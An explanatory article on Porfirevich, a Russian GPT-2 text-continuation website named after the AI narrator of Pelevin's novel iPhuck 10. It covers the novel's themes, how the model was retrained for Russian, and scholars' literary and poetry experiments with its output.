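# Porfirevich, the Russian neural text generator named after Viktor Pelevin's AI narrator

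## What is Porfirevich, and why is it named after a character in a Pelevin novel?

Porfirevich is a free website that continues Russian text. A visitor types a few words or a few paragraphs and presses a button, and the program adds a passage to the end. The visitor can ask for a different passage, or keep this one, write more and press the button again, building a story from alternating human and machine passages. The program is a Russian version of GPT-2, a text-writing system that the American company OpenAI published in 2019.

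The Russian developer Mikhail Grankin made the service in 2019. *Porfiry and Porfirevich* (Zalomkina, 2021), a conference paper from Samara University, gives the year but no month. OpenAI released the first, small version of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, so the service must have launched between then and the end of the year.

The name comes from the fiction of Viktor Pelevin, a Russian novelist born in Moscow in 1962 who studied engineering before he took up writing. His best-known books are *Chapayev and Void* (1996) and *Generation P* (1999), and he often writes about how much of what people take for reality, including themselves, is illusion. Artificial intelligence has appeared in his work since 2010, and an AI narrates his 2017 novel *iPhuck 10*.

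### Porfiry Petrovich

Pelevin's *iPhuck 10* takes place in the second half of the twenty-first century, when the Russian police run programs that solve crimes and write detective novels about them. One of these programs is Porfiry Petrovich, officially designated ZA-3478/PH0. PH0 stands for "physicality class 0", meaning that he has no body and exists only on the network, though citizens see him on their screens as a stern official in a nineteenth-century-style uniform. He says he has written 243 novels, while the publisher's blurb in the 2019 edition gives the total as 244, including *iPhuck 10* itself. Human editors cut each novel before it goes on sale, and the proceeds pay to maintain the police mainframe and the network on which Porfiry and the other robots run. In this book, the police rent him out to Marukha Cho, a wealthy art historian who needs help analysing the market in art from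 the early twenty-first century.

Porfiry explains all this in a foreword, which Viktoria Malik and Isaac Sligh translated into English as *Viktor Pelevin's iPhuck 10*. He treats detection and writing as a single operation, conducting the inquiry so that the report reads as literature from the start and using the growing novel to analyse the evidence and decide what to do next. By some estimates, this dependence on the text reduces an investigation's efficiency to 0.983 of what it would otherwise be.

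In the same foreword, he apologises for saying "I", since human grammar obliges him to use pronouns that point at an empty space. He says he feels nothing, wants nothing and does not exist even for himself. The lines on the page are traces he leaves, but they lead nowhere. He adds that, according to information held at Police Headquarters, human beings have the same fundamental nature as he does, but a person would need to spend half a lifetime in the lotus position to see it, and few manage. Zalomkina connects this idea with the Buddhist view that "person" is only a name for a bundle of mental and physical elements.

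If the narrator, Porfiry, isn't conscious, who wrote the book? He says that people created the algorithm and that its writing is based on the best Russian prose, so a human being indirectly wrote it, but "to define exactly who the author is would be rather difficult". He quotes Vladimir Mayakovsky, the Soviet poet who named 150 million people as the master of one of his poems, and remarks that the figure is probably too low by a factor of about a hundred, which would make fifteen billion authors. The number is a joke, but it fits his description of himself as a memory of how people have put words together over the last two thousand years.

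Critics have mostly accepted the narrator's description of himself. Čenys (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Magical Assistant in Victor Pelevin's Novel iPhuck 10*, observes that the algorithm presents itself as an absent subject, so that the author is dead and the text literally writes itself. The idea of the dead author comes from the French critic Roland Barthes, who described the writer as having an immense dictionary instead of passions and moods. Zalomkina treats the likeness between Barthes's dead author and a digital compiler of texts as central to the novel. Dinu (2025), in *The Algorithm as Author*, lists the redefinition of the human in relation to artificial intelligence as one of the book's four main themes.

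Čenys quotes a dissenting reading from the scholar R. N. Alkaisi, in which another narrator stands behind Porfiry. This narrator is the developer who built him and who arranges his statements to suit the capitalist order of the novel's world. The foreword gives this reading considerable support. In it, Porfiry calls the principle by which he organises text a trade secret, complains that corporate lawyers dictate parts of his introduction, and ends with a notice that all rights are reserved.

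### The son's name

A Russian patronymic comes between the first name and the surname and is formed from the father's name. Petrovich means "son of Pyotr", and Porfirevich means "son of Porfiry". The name therefore presents Grankin's program as the child of Pelevin's algorithm, and Zalomkina reads it this way, with Porfiry as the "father". Russians also use a patronymic alone as a familiar form of address, typically for an older workmate, so "Porfirevich" has a homely sound that "Porfiry Petrovich" lacks.

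Pelevin's Porfiry takes his name from Porfiry Petrovich, the investigator in Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* (1866), who draws the student Raskolnikov towards confessing to murder through long, teasing, apparently aimless conversation. Čenys finds the same manner in Pelevin's algorithm, a gifted and pitiless detective who hides behind clowning and mocks both his suspect and his reader. But when his employer, Mara, accuses him of being two-faced, Porfiry replies that duplicity requires a real face behind the false one, and that algorithms have no real face.

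The name seems to have come with the website rather than the model. Grankin's notes to his code, *Russian GPT-2* on GitHub, don't mention Porfirevich. They link to a demonstration page whose address contains the word Skynet, after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. They also link to books for further training, including Pelevin's.

### The creative finisher

Pelevin had imagined a writing machine before Porfiry. His novel *S.N.U.F.F.* (2011) is set in a distant future where Byzantium, a rich, technically advanced city, hangs in the sky above a backward country. The narrator, Damilola Karpov, films wars and air raids with a flying camera. He writes his story with a program called the creative finisher (*kreativnyi dovodchik*). He gives it a raw draft, and it returns several versions of the thought, "wrapped in the swaddling clothes of clever words", which he can adjust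 for style. The finisher takes into account everything people have ever said and all the choices of meaning preserved in the archives over the centuries.

Both characters who try the finisher give it up. Grym, a young man from the country below, stops writing altogether, and Damilola announces at the end of his account that he will stop using the program. Zalomkina cites the critic T. Nadozirnaya, who argues that the finisher guarantees that the text, its writer and even his love story will be impersonal.

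In the love story, Damilola lives with Kaya, an android he can hardly tell from a woman. He keeps asking whether anyone is inside her, framing the question in terms of the Chinese room. As Bugaeva (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Victor Pelevin*, the American philosopher John Searle devised this thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with instructions for combining Chinese characters. By following them, he gives sensible written answers to written questions, and observers outside conclude that he knows Chinese, though he understands neither the questions nor his replies. Searle's point was that a computer could likewise pass for a thinking being without understanding anything.

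Pelevin has Kaya answer Searle's argument. She retorts that a program draws her path inside her and chemistry draws Damilola's. Bugaeva concludes that the novel alternates between the two positions and applies the Chinese room to people as readily as to machines. Six years later, Porfiry makes the same argument more briefly in his courteous remark to his readers.

Zalomkina holds that Grankin's choice of name alludes to the finisher and Kaya as well as Porfiry, because all three work like the Chinese room. The patronymic supports only the link to Porfiry, but people were making the wider association at the time. On 13 November 2019, members of the Russian science forum dxdy were trying out the English GPT-2 in the thread *Text Generator (from AI News)* (2019), and one of them posted a generated passage about fish crossing the Atlantic under the heading "Creative finisher in action...". The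 writer added no explanation, evidently expecting the others to know the book.

### Language models, tokens and GPT-2

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. Mayorov (2025), in the lecture *Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, illustrates the definition with the Russian for "there was a strong draught from the window": a good model gives this sentence a far higher probability than the same four words in a scrambled order. The model can equally well give the probability of the next word when the earlier ones are known. After "In autumn there is often...", "rain" should score high. The two descriptions are equivalent, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

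P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given".

GPT-2 works with tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A rare word such as "Porfirevich" might take several tokens, while a common one takes a single token. The user enters a prompt, and the model adds a continuation. A participant in the same forum discussion, in *AI News* (2019), described the procedure in a few lines of code. The program feeds the prompt's tokens into the network, gets back the tokens that could come next, selects one and adds it to the text. It then feeds in the longer text and repeats the process, twenty times in the participant's sketch. Because the selection normally involves chance, pressing the button on Porfirevich again can produce a different continuation of the same prompt.

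The procedure also has a limit that puzzled some of the forum's members. One of them noticed that a continuation had closed a quotation that nobody had opened, and asked why such a clever program could not add the missing opening mark. The mark belonged at the start of the prompt, and the program only adds text at the end. Unlike the creative finisher, which rewrites a clumsy draft, Porfirevich leaves a user's clumsy sentence as it is and is quite likely to continue in the same style.

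OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages, most of them in English. It released the model in stages and published the largest version, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, on 5 November 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network, and has a stack of 12 to 48 similar blocks, depending on the size of the model (*Automatic Generation of German Drama Texts Using Fine Tuned GPT-2 Models*, 2023). People were struck at the time by how well it reproduced the form of a text. When a forum member asked for the top six mathematicians, GPT-2 produced exactly six names, each followed by two years in the right order. The years were nonsense. Gauss, who was born in 1777, was given the dates 1646 to 1672. The member thought the model had probably learned to put two dates after a name in a list of people, without learning the dates themselves.

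Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. The model keeps most of what it learned about language in general, but its probabilities shift towards the vocabulary and rhythms of the new text. Someone can make a model that sounds like Gogol by taking one that already writes Russian and training it a little longer on Gogol. Grankin retrained GPT-2 on a very large collection of Russian text and then on the Russian classics.

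### How far the son takes after the father

Porfiry's description of himself fits this technology surprisingly well, given that the novel came out two years before GPT-2. He says he puts words in sequence, relies on the best samples of Russian prose, and can make a new joke without fully repeating an old one. Porfirevich also produces new sentences from patterns in what people have written.

Porfirevich is less like Porfiry in how it stores text. Porfiry has a database in which every joke is on file. Zalomkina's description of Porfirevich as a program that uses all available databases and stylistic analysers fits the character better than the website. GPT-2 does not look anything up while it writes. It computes the next token from the text so far and a large set of numbers produced by training. A forum member who suspected that GPT-2 was pasting in passages it had found was correctly told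 that it generates them, although a model of this kind can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared often in its training data.

Porfiry's mistakes also differ from GPT-2's in being deliberate. In the Russian original, he says that his makers built in slips, errors and needless repetitions so that the product would seem human. GPT-2 produces them without being designed to. Given the prompt "The fly is also a helicopter", it generated text saying that the fly is a helicopter "because it is a helicopter", and repeated that it has a different shape.

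The largest difference is that Porfiry has a crime to solve. He questions witnesses and has access to surveillance data and to the cameras and microphones in taxis, and the novel follows the order of his investigation. Porfirevich computes only which token is likely to come next at each step, and nothing in that procedure represents a culprit, a motive or an ending that the story must reach. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or a few pages, so a clue in the first chapter of a novel is no longer part of the input long before the last. A user who wants a detective story from Porfirevich has to remember who did it and, like Porfiry's human editors, cut the passages that lead nowhere.

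## How was GPT-2 taught to write Russian prose?

Grankin published his code, training commands and finished models in a GitHub repository called ru_transformers. He started from two models OpenAI had already trained, a small one with 124 million parameters and a medium one with 355 million. He replaced their English vocabulary with a Russian one, then trained them on 230 gigabytes of Russian text and finally on half a gigabyte of literary classics.

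In *Towards Russian Text Generation Problem Using OpenAI's GPT-2*, Shatalov and Ryabova (2021) tested the four published sizes of GPT-2 as released and found that all of them worked very poorly in Russian. They attributed this to the models' mainly English training.

### A vocabulary for Russian

Before text reaches GPT-2, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with its number. OpenAI compiled this list using byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats until the list is full. English text soon yields "th", then "the", then whole words. But a Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes, and OpenAI's sample contained so little Russian that the merging rarely got much further than joining those two bytes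 into a letter. The tokenizer can still encode any Russian word, but it often needs almost one token per letter.

This wastes the model's window of 1,024 tokens. Another developer, who trained GPT-2 on Russian press articles with a purpose-built vocabulary, found that about 2 GB of text came to 211 million tokens, or roughly 4.5 characters each. At that rate the window holds about 4,600 characters of Russian, compared with little more than 1,000 in the worst case, when each letter takes its own token.

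Grankin built his list of word fragments with YouTokenToMe, a tokenizer from the Russian social network VK. He wrote in his GitHub notes that he began with Google's SentencePiece and switched because YouTokenToMe was much faster and made the encoded files 10% smaller. Word fragments suit Russian because its nouns and adjectives change their endings with case and number. *Kniga* ("book") also appears as *knigi*, *knige*, *knigu* and *knigoi*, and a list of fragments can store the stem once and reuse the endings for other nouns.

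He gave the new list exactly 50,257 tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the same number as GPT-2's default, along with 768 numbers to represent each token in the basic 12-layer model. These numbers form a table with one row per token. The Russian list fitted the old table, but the contents were now wrong, since a row that had represented an English word now belonged to an unrelated piece of Russian. The model had to relearn the whole table, which holds 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of all the numbers in the model.

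### The books

Repeating the first round of training starts with downloading a library in FB2, a Russian e-book format, so the 230 GB of training data seem to have been mostly books. If so, Porfirevich learned from more literary text than GPT-2, which was trained on about 40 GB of web pages. The Russian collection was about six times as large as OpenAI's in bytes but only about three times as large in characters, because Cyrillic letters take up twice as much space as Latin ones.

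The second collection was 500 megabytes, less than a four-hundredth of the size of the first. The notes link to books by Dostoevsky, Tolstoy, Pushkin, Bulgakov and Gogol for this kind of further training. Grankin used Pelevin's books for a separate version.

### Progressive unfreezing

During training, the program compares the model's predictions with the real next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Freezing a layer means leaving its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning usually adjusts every layer, as a participant explains in the forum discussion *Huggingface sequence classification unfreezing layers*.

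Grankin retrained the network gradually to protect what it had learned from English. Because the vocabulary had been scrambled, the model's first predictions were bound to be nonsense, and large corrections to every layer could have destroyed that knowledge. Some of it might carry over to Russian, such as the tendency of a name to recur or of an open quotation to close. Progressive unfreezing keeps most of the network fixed while the model learns the new vocabulary, then lets more of it change in stages.

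His training script takes an "unfreeze level", which he set to 0, 1, 2, 7 and finally −1, meaning all layers. The notes don't list which layers each level unfreezes, but level 0 must include the vocabulary table, since a frozen table would have stayed fitted to English. Within each of the first four levels, he lowered the learning rate so that the adjustments to the model were large at first and finer later.

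### What the scores mean

Grankin tracked progress by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens))

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, whose cube root is 0.1, so the perplexity is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the same uncertainty in bits per token.

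The table shows results for both models from the first round of training. Each row after the first gives the last result Grankin reports at that level.

| Layers in training | Small model, perplexity | Medium model, perplexity | Medium model, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, first run | 85–90 | 81–85 | about 6.4 |
| Level 0, last run | 73–73.5 | 63–63.5 | 6.0 |
| Level 1 | 49–49.5 | 41–41.6 | 5.4 |
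| Level 2 | 41.2–42.2 | 35.4–35.9 | 5.2 |
| Level 7 | 32.6–33 | 27.2–27.5 | 4.8 |
| All layers | 30.5–30.9 | 23.8–24.2 | 4.6 |

During training, the medium model's perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing among, fell from more than 80 to about 24. The largest single drop came with the move from level 0 to level 1.

These results don't show that the gradual method was responsible, because the model kept training throughout and Grankin reports no comparison run with every layer free from the start. Shatalov and Ryabova, who trained a medium-sized model to write Russian technology articles, got better results by doing the opposite, freeing as many layers as possible at first and then reducing the number. They probably started with a model already trained on Russian, so it didn't have to recover from a scrambled vocabulary.

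Grankin also used an unusual test text, the correspondence between Leo Tolstoy and the young Mahatma Gandhi. The scores therefore measure how well the models predict one exchange of letters, not whether a story makes sense.

These perplexity figures also can't be used to rank Grankin's models against models with other tokenizers. "The better your tokenizer the worse your perplexity, actually," he wrote in his notes. A good tokenizer makes longer tokens, and a longer token is harder to guess. The developer with the press articles ran into this when he limited tokens to five characters. The same articles then took 315 million tokens instead of 211 million, and the average loss, which is the exponent in the formula above, fell from about 2.8 to 2.02. Perplexity dropped from about 16 to 7.5, yet the model wrote far worse. The contradiction arises because the total uncertainty over the whole collection,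 which is the average loss multiplied by the number of tokens, had risen by about 8%.

### The classics and overfitting

Training on the classics brought the small model down to a perplexity of 26.2 and the medium one to 21.0. Grankin remarks that GPT-2 overfits "pretty fast", meaning that it starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. For small collections, he recommends checking the model against a separate test text and expects overfitting after three to seven epochs, or rounds of training. His results on the classics come from epoch 28 for the small model and epoch 7 for the medium one.

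A few of the published figures look unreliable. The small model has the same score, 26.22, on the classics and on a separate collection of poetry. The medium model scored 48.36 on the poetry, so one of the small model's two entries is probably a copying error. Comments among the training commands list a final perplexity of 18.99 for the medium model and 21.09 for a larger model with 774 million parameters. Both figures are followed by question marks, and the larger model is missing from the results.

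### Time and hardware

An epoch normally means one full pass through the training text. Grankin's 230 GB of text didn't fit in his computer's memory, so each of his epochs in the first round used a random sample. An epoch took 70 minutes on his Nvidia Titan RTX, a graphics card for desktop computers, and 12.5 minutes on a TPU v3-8, a set of Google processors designed for neural networks. He thought a more compact number format could cut the TPU time to eight minutes, but the model trained poorly with it.

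The runs in the table add up to roughly 1,000 epochs for each model. At those speeds, the first round would take about seven weeks on the single card or nine days on the TPU. These are rough estimates, since Grankin doesn't say which size of model he timed. He recommended that people without several graphics cards rent a TPU, and pointed out that they could apply to a Google research programme for a month's free use.

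### From probabilities to a continuation

The finished model produces a probability for each of its 50,257 tokens, and another step then chooses one. Suppose a user types "The old man opened the door and saw" and, for simplicity, only four tokens could follow. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| his son | 40% | 53% | 33% |
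| snow | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| a dog | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| a helicopter | 10% | 3% | 16% |

The program draws a token at random in these proportions. A setting called temperature (T) changes the odds before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, while a high one makes unlikely tokens such as the helicopter more likely. Many programs also discard all but the most probable tokens before drawing.

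Two draws from the second column would match 30% of the time. If the odds were the same at every step, pressing the button twice would produce the same 20-token continuation about once in 30 billion attempts.

Always taking the most probable token would produce the same text each time from the same prompt, and that text would tend to be repetitive. Shatalov and Ryabova ran about 300 training experiments, and in about 80% of them the model got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. They blamed overfitting, too low a temperature and too narrow a choice of tokens. They settled on a temperature of 0.8, because higher temperatures made the text incoherent, and had the model choose among the 40 most probable tokens.

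Long passages drift because every token the program draws becomes part of the input for the next. If the helicopter comes up, the model must continue a story with a helicopter in it. If each token had a 1% chance of turning the story somewhere new, a passage of 200 tokens would have only a 13% chance of containing no such turn. Training does little to prepare the model to recover, because in training it always predicts the next token of human-written text, while on the website it increasingly continues its own.

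Zalomkina used Porfirevich to build a passage step by step from a sentence about an elegant horsewoman riding through the Bois de Boulogne. The text soon moved to a French baroness reading on a lawn, then to two German girls reading aloud from an English book. The narrator next declared that the story was really about someone called Reich, wondered what he had been talking about, and remembered the horsewoman. The model could refer back to her because the opening sentence was still in its context window.

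### The model behind the website

It is unclear which of these models Porfirevich ran. Grankin's notes don't give the size of the model on their demonstration page, and Zalomkina, who consulted the site in March 2021, describes it only as a Russian program built by analogy with GPT-2. The medium model would have been the natural choice, because it scored better on both main collections and needed little graphics memory. Shatalov and Ryabova measured about 4.1 GB for a model of this size and 2.4 GB for the small one, while a Titan RTX has 24 GB.

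It is also uncertain whether the site later changed models. SourcePulse's *ru_transformers*, a summary of the repository, dates the last change to the code to around 2020, about a year after Grankin created it. Any later replacement would probably have come from elsewhere.

Larger Russian models soon appeared. In May 2021 Dementieva, Moskovskiy, Logacheva and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* that Russian had no model like GPT-2 until the recent release of ruGPT-3, overlooking Grankin's. The largest model described in Sberbank AI's *Russian GPT-3 models* trained for about ten days on 256 graphics processors and had a context window twice as long as GPT-2's. By 2023 Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova, in *Large Language Models for Following Instructions in Russian*, were building on a version with 13 billion parameters, 37 times as many as Grankin's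 medium model. In October 2026 a second volume of Gogol's *Dead Souls*, written by the Russian model GigaChat, went on sale. Its makers had trained GigaChat on Gogol's complete works, including his letters and drafts, Anastasia Keizerova reported in *Manuscripts Don't Burn?* (2026).

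## Who used Porfirevich, and what did scholars learn from it?

Many people seem to have used Porfirevich, but reliable figures are lacking. The Kaliningrad philologists Tatiana Tsvigun and Alexey Chernyakov chose it for an experiment partly because, they write, a great many users had already tried the site, but their paper *The Neural Poetry of Grammar and the Neural Grammar of Poetry* (2023) gives no count of visitors or texts. Press reports, public readings and performances of Porfirevich's stories are also hard to trace, though a free website like this may well have inspired some.

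The site had little competition at first. As late as 2021, Shatalov and Ryabova complained that most existing text generators worked in English.

Porfirevich also had a public gallery of texts that visitors had produced with it. Tsvigun and Chernyakov found many genres and styles there, and thought the examples proved that the program could adapt to whatever style a user supplied. The gallery is weak evidence for that, because visitors could generate text repeatedly, discard the failures and write part of the text themselves, and they presumably saved the results they liked. The saved texts may therefore be much better than the program's usual output.

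At least one programmer connected Porfirevich to a chat service. *Delirum*, an undated bot for the social network VK, uses it to continue people's messages. The bot continues every message sent to it directly but only one in sixteen in group chats. In his notes, Grankin directs readers to a separate Telegram bot, NeuroPoetBot, for poetry.

Some better-documented literary projects of the time used other models. The artist and writer Pavel Pepperstein used ruGPT-3 for a book of stories published in 2022. In 2021 a Czech team staged a play written by GPT-2. Team member Rudolf Rosa describes the production in *Five Years after the First Theatre Play Generated by GPT-2* as the world's first of a play that a large language model had generated with minimal human intervention.

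It is uncertain whether the Porfirevich site still works in 2026. Tsvigun and Chernyakov's visit on 7 February 2023 seems to be the latest dated record of it. The model could outlast the site because Grankin published its finished files, and anyone with a copy can run them.

### Joseph Grand's sentence

Zalomkina tested Porfirevich in March 2021 with a sentence from Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* (1947). Joseph Grand, a minor municipal clerk, is writing a novel that he hopes will astonish a publisher, but he keeps rewriting the opening sentence. In it, an elegant horsewoman rides a splendid horse through the flowering avenues of the Bois de Boulogne on a fine May morning. Zalomkina chose the sentence because it is so banal. Porfirevich also complemented Grand, who can only revise, because it can only add text.

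Zalomkina generated several continuations and sorted them by how predictable they were. In one, the horsewoman turned out to be "none other than the divine Lady of the Lake". Another added the dark mass of a castle that had never existed on any map. Zalomkina considered both typical of romantic fiction or mass-market fantasy, with a crude attempt to hook the reader with a mystery. The Russian word for a horsewoman, *amazonka*, also means a mythical Amazon, which may have contributed to these results.

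Two other continuations surprised Zalomkina more. One made the woman thirty years old and gave her tinted glasses and a mourning scarf, "like a proud cavalry ensign out for a stroll". In the other, she travelled several miles from something called the "Petrificus", found the right road and began to pick up speed. Zalomkina saw ironic eclecticism in both, and a more successful attempt at an unexpected turn. A reader who expects wit can easily find it in the second, but it might equally be a failure to follow the context, since "pick up speed" suits a car or a ship better than a horse in a park.

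She then built up the longer passage about the French baroness and the two German girls. It includes an English book called *English History of Our Male*, whose title is mistranslated into Russian as a history of "our little one". The narrator interrupts to remark that the story isn't bad so far, and at the end the horsewoman says something to her friends that makes them laugh. Parts of the passage reminded Zalomkina of Vladimir Nabokov, and she thought it could be developed further in interesting ways.

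Zalomkina wanted to find out which stylistic patterns the program selects to achieve a particular effect. Contrary to her account, the program has no databases or style analysers, so it does not select patterns for their effect. It produced the mourning scarf because each token in the phrase was reasonably likely after the previous ones, and nothing in the program represented the effect the phrase would have on a reader.

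This affects her closing question, which is whether critics can treat a text as literature, and analyze and interpret it as usual, if no consciousness stands behind it, only algorithms processing what people have already said. She answers with a question borrowed from Barthes: isn't the same true of every literary text?

Her experiment suggests that some of the usual methods still work. She could identify genres, hear echoes of other writers and distinguish a stale phrase from a fresh one, because these are properties of the words. It is harder to ask why the woman is in mourning. A critic reading a novel can look for the answer in the rest of the book, assuming somebody put the scarf there for a reason, but pressing Porfirevich's button again replaces the passage with one that has no scarf. Zalomkina doesn't say how many continuations she generated or why she printed these, so her taste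 also shaped the sample.

### The poetry of grammar

Tsvigun and Chernyakov asked whether a language model could detect a grammatical pattern in a poem and continue it, a narrower question that could be answered from the text itself. They started from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who argued that grammar gives a poem much of its meaning. He used the term "grammatical figure" for a grammatical form that a poet repeats as a device, as rhyme repeats a sound. A language model learns regularities from text, so it might be able to continue such a figure.

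Porfirevich suited Tsvigun and Chernyakov because they wanted to see whether a model that had not been trained specifically for a pattern would pick it up from the prompt alone. By contrast, the Russian scholar Boris Orekhov had trained a network only on hexameters, the metre of Homer, and it wrote hexameters. Tsvigun and Chernyakov say that Grankin trained Porfirevich on Dostoevsky, Tolstoy, Pushkin, Gogol, Bulgakov and Pelevin, but they leave out the far larger first round of training, in which the model had probably seen many other writers too.

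Tsvigun and Chernyakov began with the end of the first volume of Gogol's *Dead Souls*, where the narrator compares Russia to a speeding troika and asks where it is rushing. Gogol forms several of his questions with *li*, a particle that turns a Russian statement into a question. The passage they entered contains it four times, and the continuation uses it five times. The continuation's questions include whether clouds are covering him, whether an enemy is breathing down his neck and whether he is dreaming. Tsvigun and Chernyakov judged that a reader who didn't know the book could easily mistake the continuation for Gogol's writing.

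The imitation is good, and it isn't copied from the novel, which continues at this point with the ringing of the troika's bell. But the continuation keeps Gogol's rhetoric and loses his subject, because its repeated questions are about a "he", while *Rus'*, the old name for Russia that Gogol is addressing, is feminine.

Pushkin's poem "The Cloud" (1835) gave worse results. The poem addresses the last cloud of a storm, and three of its first four lines begin with *odna* ("alone"). After the first stanza, the program produced another line beginning with *odna*. After the second, it switched to steam locomotives puffing merrily and chatting to the clatter of wheels. It also lost Pushkin's metre. Tsvigun and Chernyakov suspected that the program was better at prose because of its background in prose.

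### Infinitives

The main experiment used poems with an obvious grammatical pattern. Some consist largely of infinitives, verb forms that name an action but not who performs it. Alexander Blok's 1914 poem begins "To sin shamelessly, without waking" and continues with losing count of the days and slipping into church with a hangover. Boris Pasternak's "February" begins with getting ink and weeping. The table shows the number of infinitives in each prompt and in the continuation that Tsvigun and Chernyakov print.

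| Prompt | Infinitives in prompt | Infinitives in continuation | Words in continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blok, one stanza | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Blok, two stanzas | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Pasternak, one stanza | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Pasternak, two stanzas | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Sergei Gandlevsky, three stanzas | 6 | 3 | 25 |
| Timur Kibirov, a list of slogans | 10 | 4 | 12 |

Given one stanza of Blok, the program switched to a teasing speaker who says goodbye to a "touch-me-not" and promises to catch her out. When it was given two stanzas, it continued the grammar and the mood, describing someone who breaks into sobs of pain and shame and weeps all night.

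Porfirevich produced only one infinitive when given the first stanza of Pasternak's poem. When given two stanzas, it produced five and took up the poem's theme of writing. In the generated text, someone needs to get a pen, finds only the words "I am exhausted", asks what comes next and throws the paper on the table.

Kibirov's poem combines advertising slogans, starting with a verb made from the brand name Snickers. Porfirevich added phrases about eating porridge, dropping dead, and trying to fall on the same rake, a variation on the Russian expression for repeating a mistake.

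Tsvigun and Chernyakov were puzzled that the program recognised the pattern after one stanza of Pasternak but needed two of Blok, since they counted two infinitives in Pasternak's stanza and three in Blok's. But both stanzas have three. The remaining difference is that the program's continuation of the Pasternak stanza had one infinitive and its continuation of the Blok stanza had none, which could easily be chance.

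### Poems without verbs

Afanasy Fet's "Whisper, timid breathing" (1850) has no verbs. It describes a night meeting between lovers through a list of nouns, ending with tears and the dawn. Tsvigun and Chernyakov entered the poem into Porfirevich twice and called the results an almost complete failure. One continuation was a plea for someone to believe, and the other praised the bliss of total powerlessness, "defrosting everything that offends nature". Both were very short and contained verbs.

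The continuation of another verbless poem by Fet, "This morning, this joy", went better. It used no verbs and listed familiar figures under arches, by white columns, behind glass and on trees, but it dropped the repeated "this" that links the items in Fet's list.

Porfirevich's closest imitation was of Pasternak's "Definition of Poetry", whose first stanza defines poetry in four lines that begin "This is". Russian omits the verb "is" and puts a dash in its place. Porfirevich kept the dash and the word order but added images of the sap of life dissolved in vodka, the neighing of a horse, and dawn in the smoke of a burning city. It also reused the poem's whistling and clicking.

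Tsvigun and Chernyakov think these differences arose because the program was following visible patterns in the text rather than grammar. Most Russian infinitives end in *-t'*, and Pasternak's lines all have "this" and a dash, while nominative nouns have many different endings and no such marker. But the two scholars also report cases that don't fit, such as when the program wrote *naiti* ("to find") after two stanzas of "February", although no infinitive in the prompt has that ending.

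The tokenizer is another reason for doubt. It may encode a common verb as a single token, leaving no separate ending for the model to copy. The model could still group the verb with other infinitives, because they appeared in similar contexts during training.

The program may have failed with Fet for a simpler reason, which Tsvigun and Chernyakov don't discuss. They gave it his whole poem, including the final exclamation about the dawn. In the books the model learned from, a different poem or a page of prose often comes after the end of a poem. Blok's poem and both of Pasternak's were cut off partway through, where the most likely continuation was more of the same. This can't be the full explanation, because the other Fet poem was also complete and did get a verbless continuation, but a fairer test would have cut off all the poems partway through.

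### A reader or a poet?

Tsvigun and Chernyakov conclude that Porfirevich behaves more like an average reader than like a poet. A reader doesn't notice one infinitive but begins to suspect a literary device after half a dozen, and the program was likewise more successful when the prompt contained more infinitives. A poet, in their view, works at a deeper level, by projecting equivalence from the axis of selection onto the axis of combination, as Jakobson put it. In ordinary speech, people select one word from several that could fill the same place, such as "child" or "kid", and combine it with words of other kinds. In a poem, the equivalents can follow one another, so their likeness becomes part of the meaning. Tsvigun and Chernyakov think that evidently only humans can do this so far.

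The comparison with readers is plausible but untested, because no readers took part. It relies partly on Chernyakov's 2009 finding that ordinary readers pay less attention to a poem's grammar than scholars would like and interpret the poem mainly through the associations of its words. Porfirevich sometimes did the reverse, as when its continuation of Kibirov kept the infinitives but dropped the advertising.

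The claim about poets goes further than the experiment supports. A run of "This is" lines places equivalents one after another, just as Jakobson described. Tsvigun and Chernyakov can reply that the program produced it by following the punctuation, but then the difference lies in how the text came about, which readers can't determine from the continuation alone. They warn that scholars may read their own intentions into the output, and say that a definite answer needs a more finely tuned experiment.

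After finishing the article, Tsvigun and Chernyakov tried some of the same prompts on Balaboba, a text generator from the Russian technology company Yandex that had been offline during the main experiment. Balaboba used Yandex's YaLM language model and let the user choose a style for the continuation, such as instructions for use, folk wisdom or a film synopsis. It could also recognise verse and continue it in verse, with some success. Tsvigun and Chernyakov report that its results differed from Porfirevich's in several respects but followed the same general tendencies. They print none of Balaboba's results, so readers can't check how similar they were.

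### How much one continuation can show

For most prompts, Tsvigun and Chernyakov print a single continuation. Because Porfirevich draws its tokens at random, another press of the button might have reversed some of the results. Suppose the program continues a run of infinitives three times out of four, whatever the poem and however long the prompt. In four attempts, the chance of exactly one failure is

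4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 42%

This is the most likely outcome, and it happened with the four prompts from Blok and Pasternak. The results therefore do not show whether a second stanza helps or makes no difference.

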